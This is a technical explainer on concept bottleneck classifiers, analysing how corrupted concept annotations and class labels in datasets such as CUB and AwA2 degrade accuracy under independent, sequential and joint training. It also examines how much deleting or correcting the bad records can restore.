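# Corrupted concepts and class labels in training data, and whether removing them restores model performance

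## Models that predict named attributes before the class

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Developers usually build one by supervised training. They collect inputs whose classes people have already recorded, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its predictions match the records as closely as possible. Some models also learn from records of concepts, which are attributes with everyday names, such as "has a black wing" or "has a hooked beak", that annotators mark as present or absent. People make mistakes in both kinds of record, and a model that fits the mistakes tends to do worse on new inputs. The obvious remedy is to delete or correct the bad records, but it is less clear how much of the lost performance this restores, which depends a good deal on how the model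 uses the records.

Each training example for such a model is a triple $(x, c, y)$. The input $x$ is the image. The concept vector $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ holds one number for each of $k$ concepts, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. The class label $y$ is the final answer the model should give.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the name concept bottleneck model (CBM) to a classifier of the form $f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ maps the image to $k$ concept estimates, and the label predictor $f$ maps those estimates to a class. The image affects the class only through these estimates, hence "bottleneck". Researchers had built such models for faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks then overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to convert a modern network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and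 adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. The finished model needs no concept annotations for new images. CBMs are appealing because a person can see why the model chose a class and can overwrite a concept estimate that looks wrong.

The label predictor is usually linear. For each class $m$ it computes a score

$$s_m = b_m + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{mj}\, c_j$$

and picks the class with the highest score. The weight $w_{mj}$ is the amount by which concept $j$ counts for or against class $m$, so anyone can inspect it. With 112 concepts and 200 bird species, $f$ has 22,400 weights and 200 offsets, which is tiny next to the image network inside $g$. Most of the difficulty of the task, and most of the capacity to fit wrong annotations, therefore sits in $g$.

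### Three ways to train the two parts

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions move further from the recorded values. For a concept that the annotator marked present, the standard loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present. An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, even if the annotation is wrong and the concept is actually absent. Below, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, $L_Y$ is the loss on the class, and $i$ runs over the training examples.

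Independent training fits $g$ and $f$ separately:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

During training, the label predictor $f$ receives the annotators' zeros and ones. New images have no annotations, so $f$ must use the estimates of $g$, which are probabilities in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). It may be trained on an exact 1 for "black wing" but receive 0.6 for a new image. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as a weakness of independent training, which tends to perform worse than the alternatives.

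Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to its outputs:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ trains on $g$'s concept predictions for each training image instead of the annotations, so it can adapt to concepts that $g$ predicts badly. This removes most of the mismatch, though perhaps not all of it, since $g$ is normally more accurate on images it has trained on than on new ones. In classification tasks, Koh and colleagues give $f$ the logit for each concept, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability.

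Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Now $f$ receives the current outputs of $g$, which change at every training step, and the class loss alters both $g$ and $f$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for bird photographs and 1 for knee X-rays. A small $\lambda$ can let the concept outputs carry information about the class beyond the concepts themselves. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and found signs that the joint model used that unit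 in this way. Independent and sequential models did only about as well as a model given the true concept.

On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured test errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck versions matched the ordinary network or did slightly better.

The formulas also show which predictor a wrong label can affect. Under independent training, a wrong concept value is both a target for $g$ and an input to $f$, while a wrong class label affects only $f$. Under sequential training, a wrong concept value affects $f$ only through the outputs of $g$. A wrong class label can distort the concept predictor only under joint training. These differences matter when comparing results because the two main groups working on corrupted CBM data used different training schemes.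 *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses independent training in its main experiments. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the sequential losses, as does *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the same method.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to label each one with 312 yes-or-no attributes (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of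 the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow photograph that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112 concepts.

After the vote, all birds of a species share one concept vector, so under independent training on clean data $f$ receives at most 200 distinct inputs. The usual split has 5,994 training images, about 30 per species, and 5,794 test images. The training set therefore has 5,994 class labels but 671,328 concept annotations. If 10% of each are wrong, that is about 600 wrong labels and 67,000 wrong concept annotations, so equal noise rates do not mean equal damage.

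Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection commonly used to pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues and Park and colleagues both start from an ImageNet-pretrained network, so their absolute CUB scores may be slightly inflated. The overlap matters less for comparisons between clean and corrupted training data, because every model has the same advantage.

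Four other datasets appear less often:

| Dataset | Inputs | Concepts | Class label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 37,322 animal photographs | 85 attributes | one of 50 animals |
| OAI | 36,369 knee X-ray observations | 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs | arthritis severity, four levels |
| CelebA | 202,599 face photographs | 32 facial attributes | 8 further attributes |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 skin-lesion images | 7 dermatological criteria | melanoma or not |

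AwA2, like CUB, defines attributes by class. It has one row of attribute values per kind of animal (ISTA, 2017), so every zebra has the same values whatever its photograph shows. In OAI, two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept values because radiologists assessed each X-ray individually.

The OAI dataset originally had 18 clinical signs besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because they found that such rare signs were hard to predict and that including them made the severity predictions worse. Removing a concept can therefore improve a model's performance even when the concept was not corrupted.

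### Accuracy, F1 and the share of loss recovered

Task accuracy is the share of test examples to which $f(g(x))$ assigns the correct class. Concept accuracy is the share of individual concept predictions that are correct. The two can differ widely. The clean CUB model of Park and colleagues has a task accuracy of 74.3% and a concept accuracy of 96.5%, which still means about four wrong concepts out of 112 on a typical photograph.

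Concept accuracy flatters a model for a second reason: most concepts are absent from most images. In CUB the ratio of present to absent averages about one to nine. Precision and recall deal with this by looking only at the rare cases. Precision is the share of the model's "present" predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of truly present cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

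$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts correct "present" predictions, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. Correct "absent" predictions, the easy majority, do not appear in the formula at all.

Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 1,000 test photographs. This 5% rate is about the lowest for a CUB concept, equivalent to 10 of the 200 species. A model trained on good annotations detects 45 of the 50 and produces 5 false positives. With 10 mistakes in total, its accuracy is 99.0%, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Another model, trained on bad annotations, detects only 20 of the 50 and also produces 5 false positives. It makes 35 mistakes, so its accuracy is 96.5%. Its precision is 20/25, or 0.80, its recall is 20/50, or 0.40, and its F1 is 0.53. Accuracy is only 2.5 points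 lower, even though the second model misses most of the birds that have the attribute. Predicting "absent" for every photograph would still give 95% accuracy, with an F1 of zero.

Real models show the same pattern. Koh and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the internal activity of an ordinary network to predict the CUB concepts. The probe's average concept error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for a bottleneck model, and its average F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.92.

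When there are several classes, one computes F1 for each class and averages the results. This matters most when some classes are much rarer than others. CUB has roughly equal numbers of photographs per species, so accuracy and F1 on the class stay close. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of about 0.796 and an F1 of about 0.782 after one of their repairs.

Neither measure by itself tells whether a repair has worked. For that one needs the share of loss recovered:

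$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{repaired score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

A share of zero means that the repair achieved nothing, and 100% means that the model performs as if the errors had never occurred. A negative share means that the repair made performance worse. Park and colleagues' results with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours parameters whose loss changes little under small perturbations, show why all three scores are needed. SAM removes no errors, but the shares are calculated in the same way, from task accuracy in per cent.

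| Dataset and noise rate | Clean | Corrupted | With SAM | Gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 20% | 74.31 | 50.35 | 54.21 | 3.86 | 16% |
| AwA2, 20% | 86.45 | 82.34 | 85.73 | 3.39 | 82% |
| AwA2, 40% | 86.45 | 41.85 | 46.53 | 4.68 | 10% |

The result with the largest gain in points recovers the smallest share of the lost performance, so a reader who compares only the corrupted and repaired columns would rank the three results in the wrong order.

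A share of this kind is also unreliable when the original loss is small. On AwA2 at 20% noise, the loss is 4.11 points, and the clean score has a reported spread of 0.9 points between training runs. If the clean score were 0.9 points lower, the share would rise from 82% to 106%.

When a study does not report the accuracy of a model trained on clean data, a score from another study is hard to substitute. In one experiment on CUB, Lin and colleagues corrupted 10% of the class labels, and removing the affected examples raised accuracy from about 0.773 to 0.796. That recovers 85% of the lost accuracy if a clean model would have reached 0.80, but only 30% if it would have reached 0.85. Koh and colleagues' clean score for a sequentially trained model cannot fill the gap because, at 0.757, it is below Lin and colleagues' score with corrupted labels. The clean, corrupted and post-removal scores have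 to come from the same code, training scheme and test set, and the test labels have to be correct.

A repair that changes the training method as well as the data can also change the clean score used for comparison. SAM raised CUB accuracy by 3.86 points at 20% noise, but by 4.65 points with no noise. Measured against a clean model that also uses SAM, the share of lost accuracy recovered falls from 16% to 13%. It is doubtful that even this counts as recovery, since SAM helped at least as much on clean data.

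## Three places where training data can be wrong

The training data of a concept model fits in a table. Each image has a row, each concept has a column of zeros and ones, and one more column holds the class. For CUB that makes 5,994 rows, 112 concept columns and one class column. Errors can occur at three levels:

- **Concept-level corruption** affects whole columns. The column for "has a hooked beak" may be unreliable in hundreds of rows, for example because annotators never agreed on what counts as hooked.
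- **Label-level corruption** affects the class column. Some rows name the wrong species, although their concept values may all be right.
- **Concept-label-level corruption** affects single cells. A few values are wrong in nearly every row and every column.

Lin and colleagues use a different edit at each level. For single cells, they correct the value for each (image, concept) pair on a list and keep the rest of the row. They recommend this especially for medical images, which are expensive to collect. For whole concepts, they delete the columns. Deleting $t$ of $k$ concepts reduces the concept predictor's outputs and the label predictor's inputs from $k$ to $k-t$. For class labels, which they call the data level, they delete the entire row. They also use these edits on correct data. For example, a hospital might drop an accurate column because the concept is discriminatory, or delete a correct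 row because a patient asked for its removal.

The names vary between papers. Park and colleagues write "concept noise" and "target noise". They use "concept-level corruption" for flips scattered over every column, which is concept-label-level corruption under the definitions above. In work on CUB, "class-level labels" usually means concept values that all images of a species share, not wrong species names.

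A noise rate of 10% means something different at each level:

| 10% of what | Wrong entries in CUB's training set | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 599 labels | 599 |
| Whole concepts | 11 columns, with 65,934 cells between them | potentially all 5,994 |
| Single concept annotations | about 67,000 of 671,328 cells | practically all 5,994 |

In the last case, the average image has 11 wrong concept values. The chance that an image has none is $0.9^{112}$, or about 1 in 130,000, so deleting every row that contains an error would delete the dataset. When only class labels are wrong, deleting rows is possible but wasteful, because removing 599 mislabelled rows also removes 67,088 concept annotations, most of which may be correct.

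The cell count for whole concepts is an upper limit, and reaching it would do little harm. If every value in a column were inverted, the column would still carry the same information, and a linear label predictor could reverse the sign of its weights on that column. A column filled in by coin toss would have about half as many wrong cells but carry no information.

### Patterns of error

Researchers seldom know where the real errors in a dataset are, so they usually start with data they regard as clean and add errors themselves. Park and colleagues did this in four ways.

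The main experiments use symmetric noise. Every concept annotation flips with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others. Every class label changes with probability $\gamma$ to another species chosen at random, so at $\gamma = 0.1$ a given photograph has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting any particular wrong label.

The rule flips "present" and "absent" marks at the same rate, so a rare concept gains many more false "present" marks than it loses true ones. If a concept is present in 10% of the training images (599 images), flipping 10% of its column erases about 60 true "present" marks and adds about 540 false ones. Half of the roughly 1,080 "present" marks in the column are then wrong. For a concept present in only 5% of images, about two thirds would be wrong.

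Asymmetric noise follows a fixed rule. A corrupted label of class $i$ becomes class $i+1$, and the last class becomes the first. For concepts, a flip in one column also disturbs the next column. This is meant to imitate confusion between similar categories, although adjacent categories look alike only if the dataset happens to list them that way. Unlike symmetric noise, asymmetric noise puts all the mislabelled photographs of one species under the same wrong name, where they form a consistent minority instead of scattered errors.

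Grouped noise stays within a family of related concepts, such as the wing colours. It is the kind of noise closest to a mistake that Koh and colleagues describe in the original CUB annotations, where some workers called a belly red and others called it rufous, a reddish brown. A worker who picks red for a rufous belly wrongly marks red as present and rufous as absent.

Finally, errors can be correlated. Park and colleagues first corrupted the class labels and then flipped concepts only in rows whose label had changed. A worker who hurries through a photograph might leave errors like these. At a 10% label noise rate, all the wrong concept values lie in about 599 rows. Deleting those rows would remove both kinds of error, which is impossible when the same number of flips is spread over the whole table.

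### Class noise and attribute noise

By 2004, before the concept bottleneck model, researchers on noisy data separated class noise, an error in an example's recorded class, from attribute noise, an error in the facts that describe the example. *Noise in Datasets* (Hasan and Chu, 2022) divides both further. Class noise includes misclassifications and contradictory examples, which appear more than once with different classes. Class noise arises from subjective judgement, typing errors or too little information to decide the class. Attribute noise includes wrong values, missing values and "don't care" values, which have no bearing on the rest of the example.

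Concepts can fall on both sides of this division. In an ordinary classifier for tabular data, the attributes are only inputs. In a CBM, a wrong concept annotation is class noise for the concept predictor, which in effect solves 112 small classification problems on CUB. Under independent training, it is also attribute noise for the label predictor. Results on attribute noise from ordinary classifiers carry over to CBMs only in part, because they describe only the effect on the label predictor.

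### What the majority vote in CUB repairs

Koh and colleagues were already correcting the data when they took a majority vote within each species, because each original annotation had come from a single crowdworker without expertise in birds.

A vote of this kind is very effective against independent mistakes. Take a species with 30 training photographs and a concept that is truly present in all of them, and let each annotation flip with probability $p$. The species loses the concept if at least 15 annotations flip, since a tie is not a majority:

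$$P(\text{concept lost}) = \sum_{m=15}^{30} \binom{30}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{30-m}$$

At $p = 0.1$ this happens about 3.6 times in 100 million. With 200 species and 112 concepts there are only 22,400 votes, so we would expect no wrong results. At $p = 0.4$ the probability rises to 17.5%. A truly absent concept is less likely to get a wrong result, because it takes 16 flips to create a false majority. The probability is 0.4 in 100 million at $p = 0.1$ and 9.7% at $p = 0.4$.

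The vote would cut even a 40% noise rate to about 10.5%, roughly a quarter of what it was, when there are nine absent concepts for every present one. But each remaining error now gives all 30 photographs of the species the same wrong concept label.

The calculation assumes that annotators err independently, but people who look at similar photographs often make the same mistakes. If most workers call a rufous belly red, majority voting changes the correct labels to red as well.

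The effect of an error also depends on whether it enters before or after the vote. Park and colleagues flipped values in the table that the vote had produced, and no later step averages those flips away. If they had added 10% symmetric noise to the original annotations instead, the vote would have removed nearly all of it, and the accuracy loss they measured would not have appeared. For the same reason, grouping the photographs by species and voting again would easily fix their symmetric noise on CUB at moderate rates. This works only if the class labels are mostly right and all birds of a species actually share the same concepts. It would not work for the knee X-rays in OAI, where two patients with the same severity grade can differ in their clinical signs.

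### Where real errors come from

Experiments on CUB treat the voted table as clean. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the table with the original image-by-image annotations and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Worker uncertainty is not the main reason for the disagreement, because agreement rises only to 84% among the roughly 55% of pairs for which the worker was fully certain.

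The audit gives three causes. Some parts of the bird are out of view, as when the vote assigns a leg colour to a photograph that does not show the legs. Some species vary by sex or plumage, and the vote erases those differences. Some workers were wrong, for instance in describing a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible. In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present and the voted table lists it as absent.

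The 18% disagreement is not an error rate, because either side can be wrong. A leg colour that is true of the species but hidden in the photograph is an error only if the annotation is supposed to describe the photograph. Still, the disagreement changes what a score on "clean" data means. Park and colleagues' clean model reaches 96.5% concept accuracy against the voted table. A predictor that reported only what each photograph shows could not score much above 82%, whereas one that recognised the species and looked up its usual attributes could score 100%. A repair on CUB that restores the clean score has undone the added errors but left the original ones.

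Using the individual annotations doesn't solve the problem either. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from those annotations alone, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Keeping only the annotations that workers were fully certain of made the result considerably worse. The discarded values were less reliable on average but still held information about the species, so any method that deletes doubtful data can also remove useful information.

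Errors can also arise when someone decides how to fill in blank entries. In OAI, radiologists assessed most of the clinical signs only for participants who at some point had a knee graded 2 or higher for severity on the original 0-to-4 scale, the standard threshold for arthritis on an X-ray. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set those signs to zero for everyone else, so a sign marked absent may never have been assessed. As a result, the concepts could not separate most X-rays of the lowest grade from those of the next, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. The class label was also better protected from mistakes than most concepts. Two radiologists graded the severity of each X-ray and a third settled certain disagreements, while a single reader recorded every sign except the narrowing of the joint space.

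*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an audit of training images annotated by an object-detection model, which left blank any concept it wasn't asked about. In the audit of 453 image–concept pairs, people agreed with 90.7% of the detector's "present" annotations. They also judged 72.9% of a sample of the blank concepts to be present. That sample came from concepts to which the trained model gave high scores, so the figure does not apply to blanks in general. It is still high enough to make treating blanks as "absent" hard to defend, and the paper recommends leaving them out of the loss.

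Whole columns can be bad in real data too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used Broden, a collection of images with annotated visual concepts, and tested how well an existing image model could separate the images with each concept from those without it. The researchers inspected images for the worst-scoring concepts and found that the annotations were wrong, although they had first suspected that the model had failed to recognise those concepts. They dropped 27 concepts, including "beak", "clock" and "mouth", and kept the other 143. Nearly one concept in six was thus unusable, and the true share could be higher because they inspected only the worst-scoring ones.

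#### Annotations from other models

Many developers now avoid human annotation and take concept values from a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. One converts the image and a phrase such as "black wing" into two lists of numbers and uses their similarity as the concept value. The other asks a model directly whether the concept is present, sometimes with a box around where it appears. The first method yields graded scores, so the share of wrong annotations has no obvious meaning until someone picks a cut-off.

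Debole and colleagues found that these values can differ noticeably from expert annotations, depending on the task, even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. They also found that models often predicted the right class from poor concepts. Good task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept columns are sound.

Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in CUB's concepts for each species. They report that its annotations agreed with the human ones 21.8% of the time. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's annotations reached 68.5% task accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the usual annotations.

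The agreement figure is hard to interpret because Park and colleagues do not define the measure. It may be the overlap between the concepts marked as present. It is very unlikely to be the share of matching cells, because most concepts are absent from most species, so a table of all zeros would match in about 90% of cells.

Whatever the measure, a loss of 5.8 points is small for annotations that differ so much, since randomly flipping only 10% of cells caused a loss of 16.6 points. The loss is probably smaller here because the mistakes are consistent. ChatGPT gave one answer per species, so every photograph of a crow has the same mistakes, and the label predictor can still recognise a crow as long as no other species has the same list, whereas random flips give each photograph different mistakes. If this explanation is right, the noise rate alone is a poor predictor of how much performance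 drops.

#### Contradictions in the skin-lesion data

Derm7pt shows how difficult it can be to tell which column an error is in. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) groups the dataset's 1,011 images by concept profile, meaning the full set of values for the seven dermatological criteria, and finds 305 different profiles. In 50 of them (16.4%), some images are labelled melanoma and others are not. These 50 profiles cover 306 images, including 136 of the dataset's 252 melanomas.

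A classifier that receives only the annotated profile must give the same answer to every image that shares it. The best it can do is choose the more common diagnosis each time. That gets all 705 images with consistent profiles right, and 226 of the other 306:

$$\frac{705 + 226}{1{,}011} = 92.1\%$$

No CBM can exceed this accuracy on the full dataset if its concept predictions match the annotations exactly. Nápoles and colleagues conclude that the limit applies to every CBM that passes definite concept values, rather than probabilities, to the label predictor. That is slightly too strong, because such a model can still tell apart two images with the same annotated profile if it predicts different concepts for them, though this lowers its concept accuracy.

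A contradiction of this sort can arise because the diagnosis is wrong, because a concept value is wrong, or because both are right but the seven criteria are not enough to decide the diagnosis. One pair in the dataset consists of a melanoma and a harmless seborrheic keratosis, and the annotations list only hairpin-shaped blood vessels for both. After looking at the photographs again, Nápoles and colleagues thought that both lesions had pigmentation that the annotations left out, and that the vessels in the melanoma were not hairpin-shaped. If dermatologists confirmed this, the concept values would be wrong and both diagnoses correct, so deleting either image would be the wrong repair.

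For the dataset as a whole, they favour genuine ambiguity over annotation mistakes as the explanation for the conflicting diagnoses. They base this on the conflict ratio, the share of images in a profile that have the less common diagnosis. A single mistake in a large profile gives a low ratio, and they treat values under 0.2 as typical of annotation noise. The average over the 50 profiles is 0.31.

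The argument is weaker than it looks because many profiles contain few images. If two images share a profile and disagree, the ratio is 0.5 even if a single error caused the disagreement, and a ratio below 0.2 is impossible with fewer than six images. Four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list contain exactly two images. Ambiguity is medically plausible because some of these features occur in both melanomas and harmless moles, but the ratios are weak evidence for it.

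If the concepts are insufficient to tell the classes apart, correcting annotations will not help. *DermKG* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin diseases from 48 concepts, reports that even perfect concept values from dermatologists would allow at most 38.9% accuracy in naming the exact disease. The limit exists because many diseases share a short description such as "erythematous plaque" (a raised red patch), and raising it requires information beyond the 48 concepts.

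## What wrong concept annotations do to a model

Park and colleagues trained the same kind of model on increasingly corrupted copies of CUB and AwA2. In the main experiments they applied symmetric noise to the concept annotations and the class labels at the same rate, which ran from 0 to 40%, and they averaged the scores over three training runs. The concept predictor $g$ was InceptionV3, an image network, and the label predictor $f$ was a single linear layer. Independent training on CUB gave these results, where the last column follows from the concept accuracy:

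| Noise rate | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Wrong concepts per photograph, of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 96.5 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 57.7 | 93.8 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 91.6 | 9.4 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 89.1 | 12.2 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 85.4 | 16.4 |

Task accuracy falls almost to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 species, while concept accuracy drops by only 11 points. At 40% noise, $g$ is much more accurate than the annotations it trained on, only 60% of which are correct.

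It can be, because random flips partly cancel out over many photographs. Ignoring the extra weight that Park and colleagues give to rare concepts in the loss, the estimate that minimises the loss at 40% noise is 0.6 for a concept that is truly present and 0.4 for one that is absent. A cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two, so with unlimited data the flips would not harm the concept predictions. With only 5,994 photographs, however, $g$'s estimates are less precise, and an error of just over 0.1 puts a concept on the wrong side of the cut-off.

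The 85.4% is also below the roughly 90% that a predictor would score by calling every concept absent.

Task accuracy falls less on AwA2 than on CUB, probably because AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal and CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so more of the noise cancels out on AwA2. As noise increases, AwA2 task accuracy drops from 86.5% on clean data to 85.5%, 82.3%, 77.1% and finally 41.9%. Concept accuracy drops only from 78.5% to 75.3%, so it barely reflects the halving of task accuracy.

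### The concepts that go wrong

A classification can still be correct when 16 of the 112 concepts are wrong. Suppose two sparrows differ in six concepts, and $f$ in effect picks the species whose concept list is closer to the estimates of $g$. If each concept independently had a 14.6% chance of being wrong, the wrong sparrow would be closer in about 0.5% of photographs, and the two would tie in another 4%.

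Most of the errors, though, fall on a small group of concepts. Park and colleagues compared each concept's accuracy after clean and after noisy training, and called a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average for all 112. About 23% of the concepts, or roughly 25, are susceptible. At 40% noise, $g$ predicts the susceptible concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time. About 15 of the 16 wrong concepts on a typical photograph are therefore susceptible ones. If the six concepts that separate the two sparrows are all susceptible, the predicted concepts are closer to the wrong sparrow in 55% of photographs and equally close to both in another 27%.

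The definition guarantees some gap between the two groups, since it picks out the concepts that did worst. But similar concepts were susceptible in all three runs, each with different random flips, so the pattern isn't just chance.

Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are semantically ambiguous, and that noise obscures rare concepts in particular. At 40% noise, every column contains roughly the same number of "present" marks, however rare the concept is. Rarity seems the better explanation, because an accuracy of 39.6% is worse than a coin toss, which suggests a systematic bias towards one answer. When $g$ cannot find evidence for a rare concept, the safest answer is "absent", which is right for most species and wrong for the few that have it. A species' susceptible concepts would then include most of those it actually has. This is an inference. Each concept's recall or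 F1 would test it well, but Park and colleagues report concept accuracy instead.

The susceptible concepts are also the ones that most influence $f$'s output. For each species, Park and colleagues listed the five concepts with the largest weights in a cleanly trained $f$. In 189 of the 200 species, these five overlapped with the susceptible set. By chance, all five would fall within a random 23% of concepts in about one species in 1,500. The overlap makes sense if both groups consist largely of the attributes that distinguish a species.

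Park and colleagues also tested asymmetric noise and errors confined to families of related concepts. The overall trend was much the same as with symmetric noise, though concept accuracy at 40% noise was slightly lower.

### Concept noise compared with class-label noise

Park and colleagues corrupted both concept annotations and class labels in their main experiments, so they also tested each kind of corruption alone. Corrupting only the concepts lowered task accuracy almost as much as corrupting both, while corrupting only the class labels did comparatively little harm.

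They attribute this to the structure of the model. A linear $f$ has little capacity to memorise wrong labels, and most of the learning happens in $g$. As long as the concepts from $g$ are accurate, the task of $f$ is easy. To support this, they replaced $f$ with a two-layer network, which did slightly worse, scoring 47.4% against 50.3% at 20% noise. This is weak evidence about label noise, because the difference is not much larger than the 2.1-point spread between runs and the test corrupted concepts as well as labels.

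A simpler reason, at least for CUB, is that all 30 training photographs of a species have the same concept vector when the concepts are clean, so under independent training $f$ has to make the same prediction for all of them. Even if 40% of the class labels are wrong, about 18 of the 30 photographs still have the right label and the other 12 are scattered over 199 wrong species, so the best single prediction is still the right species. Even a much larger $f$ could not memorise the wrong labels, because its input is the same for the mislabelled photographs as for the others.

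This protection is specific to datasets that define concepts by class. In OAI, where concepts vary within a severity grade, a flexible $f$ would have more opportunity to fit individual wrong grades. Independent training also helps, because it trains $g$ without class labels. Park and colleagues plotted the internal representations of three species and found that label noise barely changed their clusters. If the plots show $g$ under independent training, that result follows from the formulas.

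Comparing concept noise and class-label noise at equal rates also makes class-label noise look less harmful, because flipping a binary concept annotation destroys more information than changing a class label with 200 possible values at the same rate.

### Training schemes under noise

The scheme used to train the two predictors changes the outcome a great deal. All figures below are percentages from Park and colleagues, with concepts and class labels both corrupted:

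| Dataset and scheme | Measure | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, independent | task | 57.7 | 50.3 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| CUB, sequential | task | 66.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 | 6.1 |
| CUB, joint | task | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| CUB, independent or sequential | concept | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| CUB, joint | concept | 85.9 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| AwA2, independent | task | 85.5 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 41.9 |
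| AwA2, sequential | task | 87.6 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 70.1 |
| AwA2, joint | task | 84.2 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| AwA2, joint | concept | 74.2 | 70.1 | 65.4 | 57.4 |

#### The mismatch between training and test inputs

Independent and sequential training use the same $g$, so any difference in task accuracy must come from $f$. On clean CUB data, Koh and colleagues found almost no difference between the two schemes. Under noise, sequential training is more accurate by about 9 points at noise rates of 10% and 20%, and by 24 points at 30%. On AwA2 the gap is small until 40% noise, where it reaches 28 points.

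A likely reason is the input mismatch of independent training, though no experiment isolates it. The independent $f$ trains on annotations whose errors are spread evenly over all concepts. On new photographs it receives the estimates of $g$, whose errors are concentrated in the susceptible concepts, and it could not learn in training that these are unreliable. The sequential $f$ can give those concepts less weight. The narrower range of the estimates, which may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of at 0 and 1, probably matters less. For a linear $f$, the score of an averaged input is the average of the scores of the noisy inputs.

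The flipped annotations might instead have ruined the weights of the independent $f$. Testing this $f$ on the true concepts can separate the two explanations. At 30% noise, it then predicts the right species 89.4% of the time, so its weights are still mostly sound. The mismatch may therefore account for much of the 24-point gap, which is nearly half of the 51 points that independent training loses at this noise rate. At 40% noise on CUB, $f$ reaches only 53.1% even with the true concepts, and sequential training gains only 2 points, so the mismatch explains little of the collapse there.

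#### Right answers with wrong reasons

Joint training keeps 50.1% task accuracy on CUB at 40% noise, but its concept accuracy falls to 57.3%, or about 48 wrong concepts per photograph. At every noise rate, its concept accuracy is a few points below that of the corrupted annotations, which are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% correct. A jointly trained $g$ therefore seems to filter out none of the noise, while an independently trained one filters out much of it.

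A model with such poor concepts can still recognise half of the birds because joint training lets the concept outputs carry species information that has little to do with the concepts' names. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe a related trade-off in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Training the label predictor on predicted probabilities instead of true concepts improves its class predictions but corrupts the concept predictions.

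This is bad for anyone who chose a CBM for its explanations. Nobody would deploy the independent model at 40% noise, because its answers are obviously useless. The joint model might pass as a mediocre but working classifier, even though the attributes it lists for a bird are wrong almost as often as they are right. The problem is even easier to miss on AwA2, where the joint model's task accuracy drops only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while its concept accuracy drops from 77.8% to 57.4%.

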